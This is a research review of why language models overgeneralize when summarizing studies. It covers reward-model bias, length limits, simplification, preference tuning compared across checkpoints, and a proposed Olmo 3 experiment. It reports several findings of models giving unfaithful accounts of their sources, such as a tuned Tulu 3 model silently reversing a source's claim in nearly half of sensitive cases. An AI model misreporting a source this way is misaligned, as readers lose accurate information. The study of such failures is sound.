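Correcting only the reward's bias toward certain wording could also create a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues show that removing one bias from a reward can shift the training pressure onto a related feature, and that ordinary tests of the reward model can't detect the shift. They surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none came with enough evidence to rule this out. A chatbot no longer rewarded for sounding certain might learn to write hedged claims that are still too broad, such as "the study suggests that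 drug X works". This is conjecture, but a developer could check for it by counting the qualifiers in the model's summaries before and after the correction.

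## Does pressure to be short and readable remove qualifiers?

Qualifiers take up words, so a writer short of space may drop the comparator or the time limit before the main finding, and a reader who hasn't seen the source won't notice the omission. This could explain overgeneralization without any preference for bold claims. In experiments, models given little space drop caveats more readily than headline results, and models writing for patients drop many hedges. But preference tuning has mostly rewarded longer answers, so pressure to be brief is more likely to come from the request than from a general reward for short text.

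### One conclusion at three lengths

The table shows the conclusion of the dulaglutide trial at 30, 20 and 10 words.

| Words | Summary | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | In youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin, weekly dulaglutide (0.75 mg or 1.5 mg) improved blood sugar control more than placebo through 26 weeks. | The finding of no effect on body-mass index |
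| 20 | In youths with type 2 diabetes, weekly dulaglutide injections improved blood sugar control more than placebo did through 26 weeks. | The doses and the other treatments |
| 10 | Dulaglutide improves blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes. | The weekly schedule, the placebo comparison, the 26 weeks and the past tense |

The first two versions leave out details but still report what happened over a particular period. The last one reads as a general fact about the drug, with no sign that anything is missing.

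A tight word limit forces a writer to leave out information, but not to broaden the claim. A ten-word summary can be faithful: "In one trial, dulaglutide beat placebo on youths' blood sugar." This omits the type of diabetes, the doses and the 26 weeks, but it must be true if the trial's conclusion is, because it claims only that one trial had this result. The past tense helps, but the words "in one trial" matter more.

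The need to be brief doesn't explain LLaMA 3.3's summary of the same trial very well either. The phrase "an effective and safe treatment option" is six words long, the same length as "more than placebo through 26 weeks".

### Does preference tuning favour short answers?

Most studies of reward models, which score answers during preference tuning, have found a bias towards longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined RLHF in three settings and found that rewards rose largely because the models wrote more. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over models trained only on example answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), ten reward models scored detailed, original and concise versions of GPT-4's answers, and all ten scored the detailed versions highest and the concise ones lowest. In the human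 preference data, the answers people chose were also generally longer than the ones they rejected.

These results don't come mainly from summaries, where people may value brevity more. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does list summarization among the tasks where people typically rate thorough text above brief text, but as a general observation, not a measurement.

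Researchers have also tried to correct the bias toward long answers, which could create some pressure toward short ones. According to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), two popular chatbot tests, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, added length penalties to their scoring. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to train reward models to rank shorter answers higher. If developers overcorrect, newer models could learn to be too brief. In the tuning experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a penalty for long answers raised the model's stated confidence, but the experiment did not test whether the penalty also broadened the model's claims.

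Models don't behave as if training had taught them to be as brief as possible. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) asked five open models for very short summaries of 35,621 biomedical abstracts and gave them the word count of a researcher's own summary as a guide. The researchers' summaries averaged 25 words. Gemma 3 came close at 29, but Llama 4 averaged 43, DeepSeek-R1 60, gpt-oss 62 and Qwen3 153. A few extremely long outputs inflate the averages for Llama 4 and Qwen3.

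The models' summaries were also harder to read than the researchers' summaries on all seven readability formulas that Lyu and Ke applied. They were even harder to read than the abstracts, except that Llama 4's were slightly easier on one formula. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models relied too heavily on technical terms. A plain request for a very short summary did not lead these models to simplify.

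Other tests show that a model can keep to a length limit when the request gives it in words rather than tokens. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025), a model averaged 98 words when asked for 100 words, but 162 tokens when asked for 100 tokens. When asked only for a "short" summary, it averaged 127 words, which is plenty of room for the qualifiers in the dulaglutide conclusion. A request for one sentence leaves far less room for them.

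### What happens when space is limited?

The most detailed test of a fixed length limit comes from finance. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models condense quarterly filings and earnings calls from large US companies into a fixed number of bullet points, about 4 per cent of the original length. They split each filing into single facts and labelled each one as a headline result, context or boilerplate. Context included caveats, comparisons and facts that offset the headline.

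Context made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but 9 per cent of those in the summaries, so a contextual fact was about 30 per cent as likely to survive as any other fact. The summaries of earnings calls kept most of their context. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the calls being shorter, which let more of their facts fit within the limit. But the summaries of calls and filings were about the same fraction of the original length, so length may not be the whole reason.

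The researchers also asked two other models whether each text suggested that the company's shares would rise, fall or stay level. Using GPT-5.4 mini's summary instead of the full filing changed the answer in 31.5 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent when the models reread the filing. When a summary had changed the answer, adding the missing context restored the original answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 16 to 19 per cent for adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts.

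Allowing longer summaries did not fully solve the problem. In a smaller test with limits from 5 to 40 bullet points, longer summaries shifted the judging model's probabilities less, but its final answer still changed much more often than when the model reread the original text.

When Lee and colleagues changed the instruction to ask for the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret each point, the share of changed answers for filings fell from 31.5 to 21.2 per cent, although the summaries were about the same length. For earnings calls, the drop from 24.9 to 22.1 per cent could be due to chance. The result for filings suggests that the loss comes partly from which details the model keeps, not only from the length limit. However, the study doesn't count broadened claims, and a missing caveat, such as one about next year's costs, would not always have limited a claim's scope.

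Results from tests of general faithfulness are less consistent. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a length limit lowered the rate of unfaithful summaries from 9.0 to 5.6 per cent for Llama-70B but raised it from 15.7 to 18.2 per cent for Jais-70B. The paper acknowledges that a shorter summary has fewer words in which to make a mistake. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) similarly found that longer answers to questions received clearly lower faithfulness scores on one of three benchmarks (a correlation of −0.56), so part of the apparent advantage of concise answers came from their length. A score that mainly penalizes unsupported additions could therefore improve even as summaries lose qualifiers.

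Removing a length limit doesn't always help either. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), the best quality score fell on all four document collections when the researchers dropped a 100-word cap. On a set of government reports and bills, for example, it fell from 6.69 to 5.80. But the new prompt also gave the summary a different purpose and audience, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

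Requests for brevity can do harm outside summarization too. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based on satirical or misleading material, with either a neutral instruction or one such as "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 models, by up to 20 per cent. The researchers, who work for the AI testing company Giskard, suggest that a short answer leaves out the explanation needed to reject a false claim. This is only indirect evidence about qualifiers, because the models had no source to summarize.

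### Simplifying without shortening

Text for lay readers is often longer than the original because it explains technical terms. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, the simplified discharge summaries had more words than the originals but were written at a tenth-grade reading level instead of a college level. The effects of simplification and compression are therefore worth measuring separately.

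A target reading level can still put pressure on qualifiers. The widely used Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Shortening the dulaglutide sentence from 20 words to 10 lowers the first term by 3.9 grades. A writer can get most of that reduction by splitting the sentence instead: "Weekly dulaglutide improved blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes. The trial lasted 26 weeks and compared it with placebo." These sentences average 11 words and keep both limits.

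Text that stays faithful to its source often scores as harder to read on readability formulas. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) found that explicit constraints meant to keep patient summaries close to the medical record substantially raised the summaries' reading grade. These formulas measure word and sentence length, though, not how difficult the ideas are.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, compared summaries for clinicians with plain-language versions for patients. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b 1,200 clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". They then checked whether the conditions in the output were stated with the same certainty as in the source. The guarded prompt told the models to add no diagnoses and to preserve uncertain statements. The table gives the range across the three models.

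| Task | Prompt | Same level of certainty | Stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for clinicians | Basic | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for clinicians | Guarded | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Rewrite for patients | Basic | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Rewrite for patients | Guarded | 43–48% | 34–40% |

All three models kept the original certainty less often when they wrote for patients, even though that task did not ask for a concise text. Plain language therefore seems to add its own pressure. An inability to recognize hedges doesn't fully explain the loss, at least for Gemini, which sorted 78 per cent of 500 phrases correctly into five categories when Du and colleagues asked it directly.

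The rates are approximate because a program extracted the phrases, and reviewers found it correct 82 per cent of the time. More than a third of the phrases were denials, such as "no evidence of", so the figures don't measure hedges alone. Turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" makes the claim more certain but doesn't change its scope, and the study doesn't show how often the models dropped a patient group or a time limit.

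*The ethics of simplification* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to whether simplifying a text broadens its claims. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote 500 radiology reports at each of 17 grade levels, and ten radiologists each checked a sample of the rewrites of their own reports. Accuracy held steady from grade 13 down to grade 11, then fell significantly at lower grades. At grade 7, 20 per cent of reports had errors that could have changed a patient's care, mainly through omission, incorrect conversion or "inappropriate generalization".

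The researchers used "inappropriate generalization" to mean replacing the name of a disease or body part with a broader term that distorts the meaning. This broadens a statement's subject but differs from extending a trial result to new patients. Their prompt specified only the grade level and did not ask the model to preserve anything, so a better prompt might have lowered the threshold.

Other medical studies report fewer problems. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) combined 38 studies in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* and found errors in 7.2 per cent of simplified reports. Clinically significant errors affected 0.9 per cent, but only two studies measured them. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, ten simplified versions of each of five medical texts kept all the relevant content. Simplification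 can evidently keep important information, and the risk of losing it probably depends on how far the request lowers the reading level.

### What readers prefer and what experts restore

In the studies that Alabed and colleagues combined, patients and other lay readers rated their own understanding of simplified reports at an average of 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.16 for the originals. These ratings measure perceived understanding, and a report may feel easier to understand because it omits a caveat.

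Im and Färber (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, found a similar preference among readers with scientific training. GPT-4o mini simplified expert-written summaries of computational linguistics papers, and readers from other scientific and technical fields compared the two versions. They preferred the model's version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments and for simplicity in 70. The most common judgment on naturalness was no difference, with 42 judgments.

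Computer scientists then edited 47 of the simplified summaries, with instructions to preserve technical terms and the strength and scope of claims. In one, the model had changed "computational lexicon" to "computer-based dictionary", and the editor restored the original term. The source also described the dictionary's entries as "not suitable" for direct use in generating text. The model wrote that using them this way was "not easy", which understated the limitation, and the editor changed the wording to "not directly suitable".

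The model sometimes kept qualifiers. In its summary of a paper on sentence parsing, it specified that a result of 86.6 per cent applied only to sentences of up to 40 words. But it called the score "accuracy", although the source used a different measure (F1), and added that the system "performed quite well".

Im and Färber did not count how many edits restored a qualifier or show the edited versions to the original readers. The edited texts scored about one school grade harder on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, but readers might have found them just as clear. If raters in preference tuning judge summaries mainly by how easy they are to understand, they could reward changes such as replacing "not suitable" with "not easy", even though this saves no words.

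## Does the training explanation fit the differences between models?

The training explanation fits only part of the evidence. Two studies from 2026 compared the same models before and after preference tuning, and both found that this tuning can make summaries less faithful. But neither measured how broad the summaries' claims were, and preference tuning doesn't clearly account for the differences between the ten models in the 2025 study.

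### The explanation and its links

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that newer models overgeneralize more because of how developers tune them to be adaptable. One possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training disrupts a skill the model had already learned. The other is tuning for helpfulness, which may teach a model to favor plausible, widely applicable answers over strictly accurate ones. Broad statements could then be a way to appear helpful to as many users as possible.

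The same paper later offers another explanation. Most of the models overgeneralized consistently when retested, so they may have absorbed a bias from their training text, much as models pick up gender or political bias. But this consistency doesn't favour either explanation, because a habit from either pretraining or preference tuning would persist across tests.

The helpfulness account depends on five claims, and most of the direct evidence for them concerns certainty.

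| Claim | Direct evidence |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer confident, broad wording | They slightly dislike hedges. Their view of scope is untested. |
| Reward models learn the preference | They mark hedges down, often heavily. Scope is untested. |
| Tuning amplifies it | Mixed. Confident wording increased in some older models but not in one recent experiment. |
| The effect carries over to summaries | Tuning can lower general fidelity, but the studies don't separate out certainty or scope. |
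| It widens scope as well as certainty | None |

Catastrophic forgetting is harder to test, because Peters and Chin-Yee don't specify which skill the models lost. A model that could no longer keep track of scope might be expected to narrow claims as well as broaden them, but LLaMA 3.3 broadened most of the medical abstracts it could have broadened and narrowed only 2 of the 20 it could have narrowed. This looks more like a tendency towards one kind of wording than a lost skill. It isn't decisive, though, because a model that had only become worse at copying details would also broaden claims whenever it left out a limit.

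### Ten tuned models and no base model

All ten models in the 2025 study had been tuned, so the study can't isolate the effect of tuning. The companies' models also differ in their pretraining text, size and hidden instructions. The closest comparison is between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3, which both have 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Size therefore doesn't explain why LLaMA 3.3 broadened far more conclusions. But Meta changed both the pretraining text and the tuning between the two versions, and either could be responsible.

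Preference tuning is evidently not enough to produce a large effect, because GPT-3.5 and the Claude models were also preference-tuned and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. How much these exceptions count against the explanation depends on how precisely the study measured them. The table gives approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals for the odds ratios, calculated from the coefficients and standard errors in the preprint by Peters and Chin-Yee. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the abstracts.

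| Model | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.3 | 0.5 to 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 0.98 to 2.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3 | 0.95 to 5.5 |

Only Claude 2 is a clear exception. Its interval excludes an effect as large as GPT-4 Turbo's (about 2.6), while the other three intervals include it. GPT-3.5 probably tends mildly to broaden claims. With the basic prompt, it broadened 23 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed 9, and a split that uneven would happen only about 2 times in 100 if both were equally likely.

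Claude 2's restrained scope counts against any claim that preference tuning always leads to overgeneralization. The training explanation could still hold if Anthropic's tuning rewarded different answers. The 2024 study of hedging by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gives this some support, since it found that the GPT and LLaMA 2 chat models leaned strongly towards expressions of certainty, while Claude 2 was more balanced. But that study shares only a handful of models with the study of summaries, and GPT-3.5 fits the link between certainty and overgeneralization less well, since it broadened claims only mildly.

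The reply also makes the explanation difficult to refute. If we assume that tuning rewarded fidelity in every faithful model, no pattern of results could contradict the explanation. Testing it would require the preference data used to tune each model, which companies rarely publish.

None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, but their rates rose with each version, from −1 to 20 per cent. A difference as large as the one between Claude 2 and Claude 3.7 would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tries, according to a rough test that treats the two sets of summaries as independent. More tuning for helpfulness could explain the increase, but so could the change from the API to the website or a difference in pretraining.

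Peters and Chin-Yee reason that if tuning for helpfulness causes overgeneralization, a model still in development should overgeneralize less than a finished one. They point to ChatGPT-4.5, a research preview, which had a lower rate than most of the other new models. This is weak support, because a preview model that answers requests in a chat window has already been tuned. The "preview" label describes how OpenAI offered the model and gives little indication of how much preference tuning it had received. Also, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were finished products, but their rates were no higher than ChatGPT-4.5's.

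### Do larger and more instructable models do worse?

To support their finding about newer models, Peters and Chin-Yee cite *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), in which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023. The tests covered addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule, and the researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Tuned models gave more correct answers than untuned ones, but tuned models also avoided far fewer questions and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

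Preference tuning may contribute to this pattern, since Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues note that tuning has usually penalized answers that hedge or look uncertain. But it can't be the only cause. The pattern also appeared in BLOOM, whose tuned versions had instruction tuning but no preference tuning, and wrong answers became considerably more common as the untuned models got larger. Much of what the researchers counted as avoidance in untuned models was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it doesn't show that those models were more cautious.

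The tasks also differ from summarization. A model that can't solve an anagram has good reason to decline, but a model summarizing the dulaglutide trial can find the 26-week limit in the text it was given.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report a source faithfully when it contradicts what they have learned. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presented as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accept and the other made the opposite claim. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure was the gap in the share of faithful summaries between the accepted claims and the opposing ones.

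Larger models generally had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap when simply asked for a summary, at 32.3 points. But on sensitive topics it refused to summarize the document in 46.6 per cent of cases, which a reader would notice, and reversed the source's claim without warning in only 1.3 per cent. Its gap therefore can't be compared directly with the 2025 results, in which summaries made claims broader than the source's without saying so.

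### The same model before and after tuning

Comparing two stages of one model removes most of the many causes that could explain a difference between two companies' models. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) compares models before and after tuning on people's overall preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Fidelity was measured with AlignScore, an automatic score for how well the source supports a summary. The table shows the results, along with those from a second kind of tuning that rewarded agreement with the source.

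| Model | Before | After tuning on overall human preferences | After tuning on agreement with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

Training on general preferences lowered the score for all three models. The fall was small for LLaMA, perhaps because Meta had already tuned it on preferences, or because a stronger model is less affected by this training. BART and GPT-J are cleaner cases because they had been trained on example summaries but not on preferences. However, both are old models, and the evidence on GPT-J is mixed, since its score on FactCC, an older measure of consistency, rose from 30.9 to 34.1.

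These drops in score don't show that the summaries became broader. When Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT compare summaries and explain its choices, it preferred the summaries from general preference tuning partly because they contained more detail. Each extra detail is another chance for error, so a summary could keep more qualifiers and still score lower.

Zahraei and colleagues followed newer models through their training. The first three rows of the next table show checkpoints, or saved versions, that developers had released. For the last two rows, the researchers tuned Llama 3.1 8B themselves, once with all the usual data and once without the data meant to make a model safe. The figures are the gaps, in percentage points, between accepted and opposing claims.

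| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all data | 9.7 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no safety data | 8.7 | 20.2 |

The gap at least doubled in every case. This is the strongest evidence here that preference tuning can cause unfaithful summaries, because each pair of figures comes from the same model. Instruction tuning also contributed. In the two controlled runs, the gap after instruction tuning was already more than 40 per cent of its later size, although some of it may have come from the base model, whose gap is unknown. The last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, did not remove the gap in any model family.

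On sensitive topics, Tulu 3 70B summarized 90.9 per cent of opposing documents faithfully after instruction tuning but only 36.3 per cent after preference tuning. The share of summaries that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6.2 to 46.9 per cent. These errors are serious, and they don't look like excess confidence.

Most of the gap must come from something other than safety training, although safety training is a plausible cause because it teaches models not to spread dangerous claims. Removing the safety data made summaries on sensitive topics more faithful, by 7.5 points after preference tuning. But the overall gap hardly changed, partly because summaries of factual and mathematical documents became slightly less faithful.

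The reward model's scores don't give a simple answer either. Zahraei and colleagues checked the Tulu 3 reward model and found that it preferred the faithful response in 97.4 per cent of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6 per cent on sensitive ones, where the models were least faithful. A second way of pairing the responses gave a conflicting result. The measurements also don't show whether the problem lies in the preference data or in direct preference optimization, the method the developers used to train on those data.

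It is uncertain how much this relates to overgeneralization. The gap nearly disappeared on subjective topics, where the models had no firm belief, and models were almost always faithful to claims they accepted. The dulaglutide abstract contains nothing that a model would be likely to reject. A model that replaces a source's claim with what it has learned might also replace "superior to placebo through 26 weeks" with "effective". That would fit Abassy and colleagues' finding that models accept generics largely because they judge them to be true. But this is conjecture, because the experiment did not count lost qualifiers.

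Only one of these comparisons includes a base model. Zahraei and colleagues took faithful and unfaithful summaries written by the final version of OLMo 3 7B and compared the probabilities that earlier versions assigned to them. Every version favoured the faithful summaries overall. On sensitive topics, this tendency dipped sharply at preference tuning and was weaker in the final model than in the base model. On factual, mathematical and subjective topics, it was stronger in the final model.

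This is some evidence against catastrophic forgetting. If tuning had damaged a general ability to stick to the source, the preference for faithful summaries should have weakened on ordinary topics as well. However, the test covers one model, and the base model scored summaries but didn't write any. It might have favoured faithful summaries when scoring and still written less faithful ones itself.

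### Rewarding agreement with the source

If the wrong reward can make summaries less faithful, a better reward might make them more faithful, and researchers have tried this for several years. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded a model when a classifier judged that the source entailed the model's summary. They warned that more consistent summaries might also be less informative or copy more of the source's wording. Copying could preserve qualifiers, but a less informative summary could easily omit them.

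Other methods train on pairs of summaries. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) did so without human judgements, treating a summary produced by searching for highly probable wording as the better one and a more random summary as the worse one. This worked better than training on example summaries alone. How it compared with using human preferences depended on the method for selecting each word.

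Sampling words at random can reduce a model's agreement with its source. In tests by Ye and colleagues on BBC articles, the LLaMA model scored 83.6 for agreement with the source when it always chose the most probable next word and 67.3 when it sampled at random. This is in line with the lower rate of broad claims at temperature 0 in the 2025 study.

In their own method, Ye and colleagues had each model write two similar summaries of a text and scored both with two automatic measures of consistency. They discarded the pairs on which the measures disagreed (about three in ten) and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring summary in each remaining pair. Fidelity rose for all four models on both collections of texts. The gains ranged from 24.7 points for BART on BBC articles to 0.7 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Errors in the "Quantifier" category, probably the closest to changes of scope,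 mostly became less common, although ChatGPT classified the errors.

Two results give reason for caution about using such rewards to prevent overgeneralization. ChatGPT chose the more faithful summaries over those from general preference tuning in only 39 to 43 per cent of comparisons, so a developer who selects models by overall quality might discard the more faithful model. The faithful summaries were also more abstract and left out details, which Ye and colleagues interpret as a way of reducing the risk of inconsistency. A model could learn to avoid errors about a trial's length by never mentioning it. The reward would discourage this only if the automatic measures could detect that omitting the length makes the claim broader.

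The training pairs matter for the same reason. *TrueBrief* (2026) trained small models to prefer faithful summaries to ones with invented or contradictory content, and how much this helped depended heavily on the quality of the pairs. Pairs that covered both kinds of error gave the best results. If no pair contrasts a qualified claim with an unqualified one, training does little to teach the model the difference.

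Some forms of fidelity training can also do damage. In early experiments, Ye and colleagues used the automatic scores directly as rewards, and catastrophic forgetting was very common unless both the model and the scoring system were large. They never saw it when they converted the scores into preferences. Forgetting is therefore a risk of tuning, but in these experiments it came from an unstable way of rewarding fidelity, which is not the cause Peters and Chin-Yee propose.

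Rewarding fidelity can train unfaithful behaviour out of a model, but that doesn't show what caused the behaviour. BART had no preference tuning before Ye and colleagues trained it on BBC articles, so something other than preference tuning must have caused its low starting score of 61.9. The cause was perhaps the human-written summaries it had learned to imitate, which Maynez and colleagues had found to contain unsupported additions. Training on preferences for fidelity still raised the score to 86.6.

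Repeating the suspected training stage with different preferences gives better evidence about the cause. Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of opposing documents were the preferred answers, then repeated only the preference tuning. The gap was 10.7 points instead of 21.6, close to their model's 9.7 points after instruction tuning. The effect of preference tuning therefore depends heavily on what the preferences reward, and it doesn't have to make summaries less faithful. But the new pairs taught faithfulness directly as well as replacing the old ones, so the experiment can't show how much harm the original preferences did.

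## What experiment would separate a structural failure from an artefact?

A decisive experiment would vary the training stage, the prompt, the temperature, the length limit and the scoring method one at a time, and count how many of the source's qualifiers each summary keeps. Earlier studies varied some of these, but the ones that compared training stages did not measure how broad the summaries' claims were. Researchers could run the whole experiment on an open model, because some developers release checkpoints from every stage of training.

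### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "broadening" means the share of summaries whose main claim is broader than the source's.

| Explanation | Training stage | Prompt | Temperature | Length limit | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model already broadens, and later stages change little | Broadening persists when the request names scope | Lower at 0 if broad wording is common but not the most likely | Little change | All valid methods find it |
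| Instruction tuning | Broadening rises between the base and instruction-tuned models | As above | As above | Little change | All valid methods find it |
| Preference tuning | Broadening rises between the instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models | As above | No lower at 0 if tuning made broad wording the most likely | Little change | All valid methods find it |
| Pressure to be brief | Similar at every stage for summaries of equal length | Asking for a longer summary helps | Little change | Broadening falls as the limit rises | All valid methods find it |
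| Prompting artefact | Similar at every stage with a plain request | Broadening disappears when the request names scope | Little change | Little change | All valid methods find it |
| Rubric artefact | Changes only if verb tense changes | Disappears if the request fixes the tense | Follows tense | Little change | Disappears when scorers count qualifiers |

The temperature column is the least useful for finding a cause, because pretraining and preference tuning can produce the same word probabilities. The training stage is the most useful for separating the causes, and the prompt and the scoring method reveal the artefacts.

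### Source texts with planted qualifiers

Published abstracts make poor test material because many already state their conclusions broadly, and a model may add information about the drug being studied from its training data. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing the findings and deciding which limits each text contains.

Pawar and colleagues came close to this in September 2026 with their set of financial summaries. They had a language model write 200 fictional finance texts of about 500 words, each designed to provoke one kind of error or, for the controls, to be easy to summarize. Ten kinds of error were possible, and two of them matter here:

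- For "over-generalisation", the model had to limit every claim to a region, period, client group or product. In the example it received, use of digital advice tools rose 12 per cent among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in a single quarter.
- For "omission of qualifiers", it had to attach wording such as "subject to regulatory approval" to at least four or five important claims, so that dropping the wording would turn "may acquire" into "will acquire".

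The second category mostly covers hedges, despite its name. But one of its suggested phrases, "under certain market conditions", limits scope, so the two categories don't fully separate scope from certainty.

GPT-4.1 then compared each summary with its source and listed the types of error it found. Pawar and colleagues ran this check twice and counted an error if either run reported one, which catches more real errors but also raises more false alarms. They report no error rates by type, so their results don't show whether models drop limits on scope more often than hedges. The 200 texts would also be a small set for that comparison, with about 18 in each group if they were divided evenly among the ten errors and the controls. The texts are not public, but the instructions for generating them are, so other researchers could produce a larger set.

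In a test set built for this question, each text could report one main finding about an invented drug, limited by a population, a dose, a comparison and a period. Half the texts would state the finding in the past tense and half in the present, so that tense and scope vary independently. Each text would also have a counterpart that supports a general claim, such as a review of many trials in patients of all ages, at several doses and over several years, so that a broad summary of the counterpart would be faithful.

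The twins make it possible to tell a general leaning towards broad wording from a loss of the ability to follow the source. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, makes a similar separation with signal detection theory, a method from psychology, in a study of how language models judge texts. Applied to summaries, the measure of ability is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of broad sources that get a broad summary, and *F* is the share of narrow sources that get one. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The figures below are invented.

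| Model | Broad summaries of broad sources | Broad summaries of narrow sources | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| After, with a leaning towards broad wording | 90% | 35% | 1.67 |
| After, with less ability to follow the source | 80% | 35% | 1.23 |

Both tuned models broaden 35 per cent of the narrow sources, so testing them only on narrow sources would not distinguish them. The first has merely become more likely to write broad claims, as the explanation based on raters' preferences predicts. The second has become worse at matching its source, which is closer to what catastrophic forgetting would produce.

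### Comparing the checkpoints

Olmo 3 is a suitable model family for this experiment. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the release includes every stage, checkpoint and piece of training data for the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four checkpoints for the 7B version: the base model, the model after instruction tuning, the model after direct preference optimization, and the final model. Anyone can download them without applying for access.

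The study could then proceed in five steps:

1. Write 200 narrow source texts and their 200 broad twins.
2. Have each checkpoint summarize every narrow text with three requests: a plain one, one that asks for accuracy, and one that asks for the population, dose, comparison and period.
3. Repeat this at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and with limits of 30 and 100 words. With four checkpoints, this makes 48 summaries of each narrow text, or 9,600 in total. The twins need only the plain request at one temperature and one length, which adds 800.
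4. Remove all signs of which checkpoint and request produced each summary, shuffle the summaries, and score them with both a checklist of qualifiers and the 2025 rules. Two people code the 1,600 summaries in the main comparison, which uses the plain request at 0.7 with the 100-word limit.
5. Compare the checkpoints text by text, with hedges counted separately from qualifiers.

A model can do the rest of the scoring, provided the same one scores every checkpoint. When Singha Roy and colleagues tested three models as judges on the 73 human-scored claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much harsher than GPT-5. For claims from GPT-5.6 Luna, Sonnet's average score was 2.88 out of 5, compared with 1.71 from GPT-5 and 1.96 from one of the human scorers. But all three models ranked the three systems in the same order as that person. The choice of judge can therefore greatly change the measured rate without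 changing how the checkpoints compare. Human coders are still necessary because a model may rate generic claims as more acceptable than it should, as Peters and colleagues found with ChatGPT-5.

Laubrock's results show why the instruction-tuned checkpoint has to be included. He compared base models with their tuned versions on whether they could tell human-written German texts from machine-written ones. Tuning made the models' answers worse on average, lowering *d*′ by 0.34. In the two models with checkpoints for each stage, the change came from instruction tuning. A researcher who compared only the base and final models might have attributed the change to preference tuning.

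In the same study, tuning improved the models' answers about whether negated statements were true. A training stage's effect on one kind of judgement evidently doesn't reliably predict its effect on another, so scope needs its own test.

One model family isn't enough for a general conclusion. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, uses 21 published checkpoints from seven families, with a base, an instruction-tuned and a further-tuned version of each. Running the experiment on the same checkpoints could show whether a result from Olmo 3 holds in other families. The families differ in their training data and methods, so researchers should first compare checkpoints within each family. They also have to identify which model each tuned version was trained from. InternLM2, for example, has two published models without instruction tuning, and the tuned version descends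 from only one of them.

### Prompting a base model fairly

If researchers simply ask a base model for a summary, it may continue the abstract instead, and they would learn little about scope by comparing that text with a chatbot's summary.

The usual solution is to show the model a pattern. The prompt contains three abstracts, each followed by the heading "Summary" and a finished summary, and then the new abstract and the same heading. The researchers keep what the model writes up to the next heading. The examples can also set the length, since a model that has just read three 30-word summaries will probably write another of about that length.

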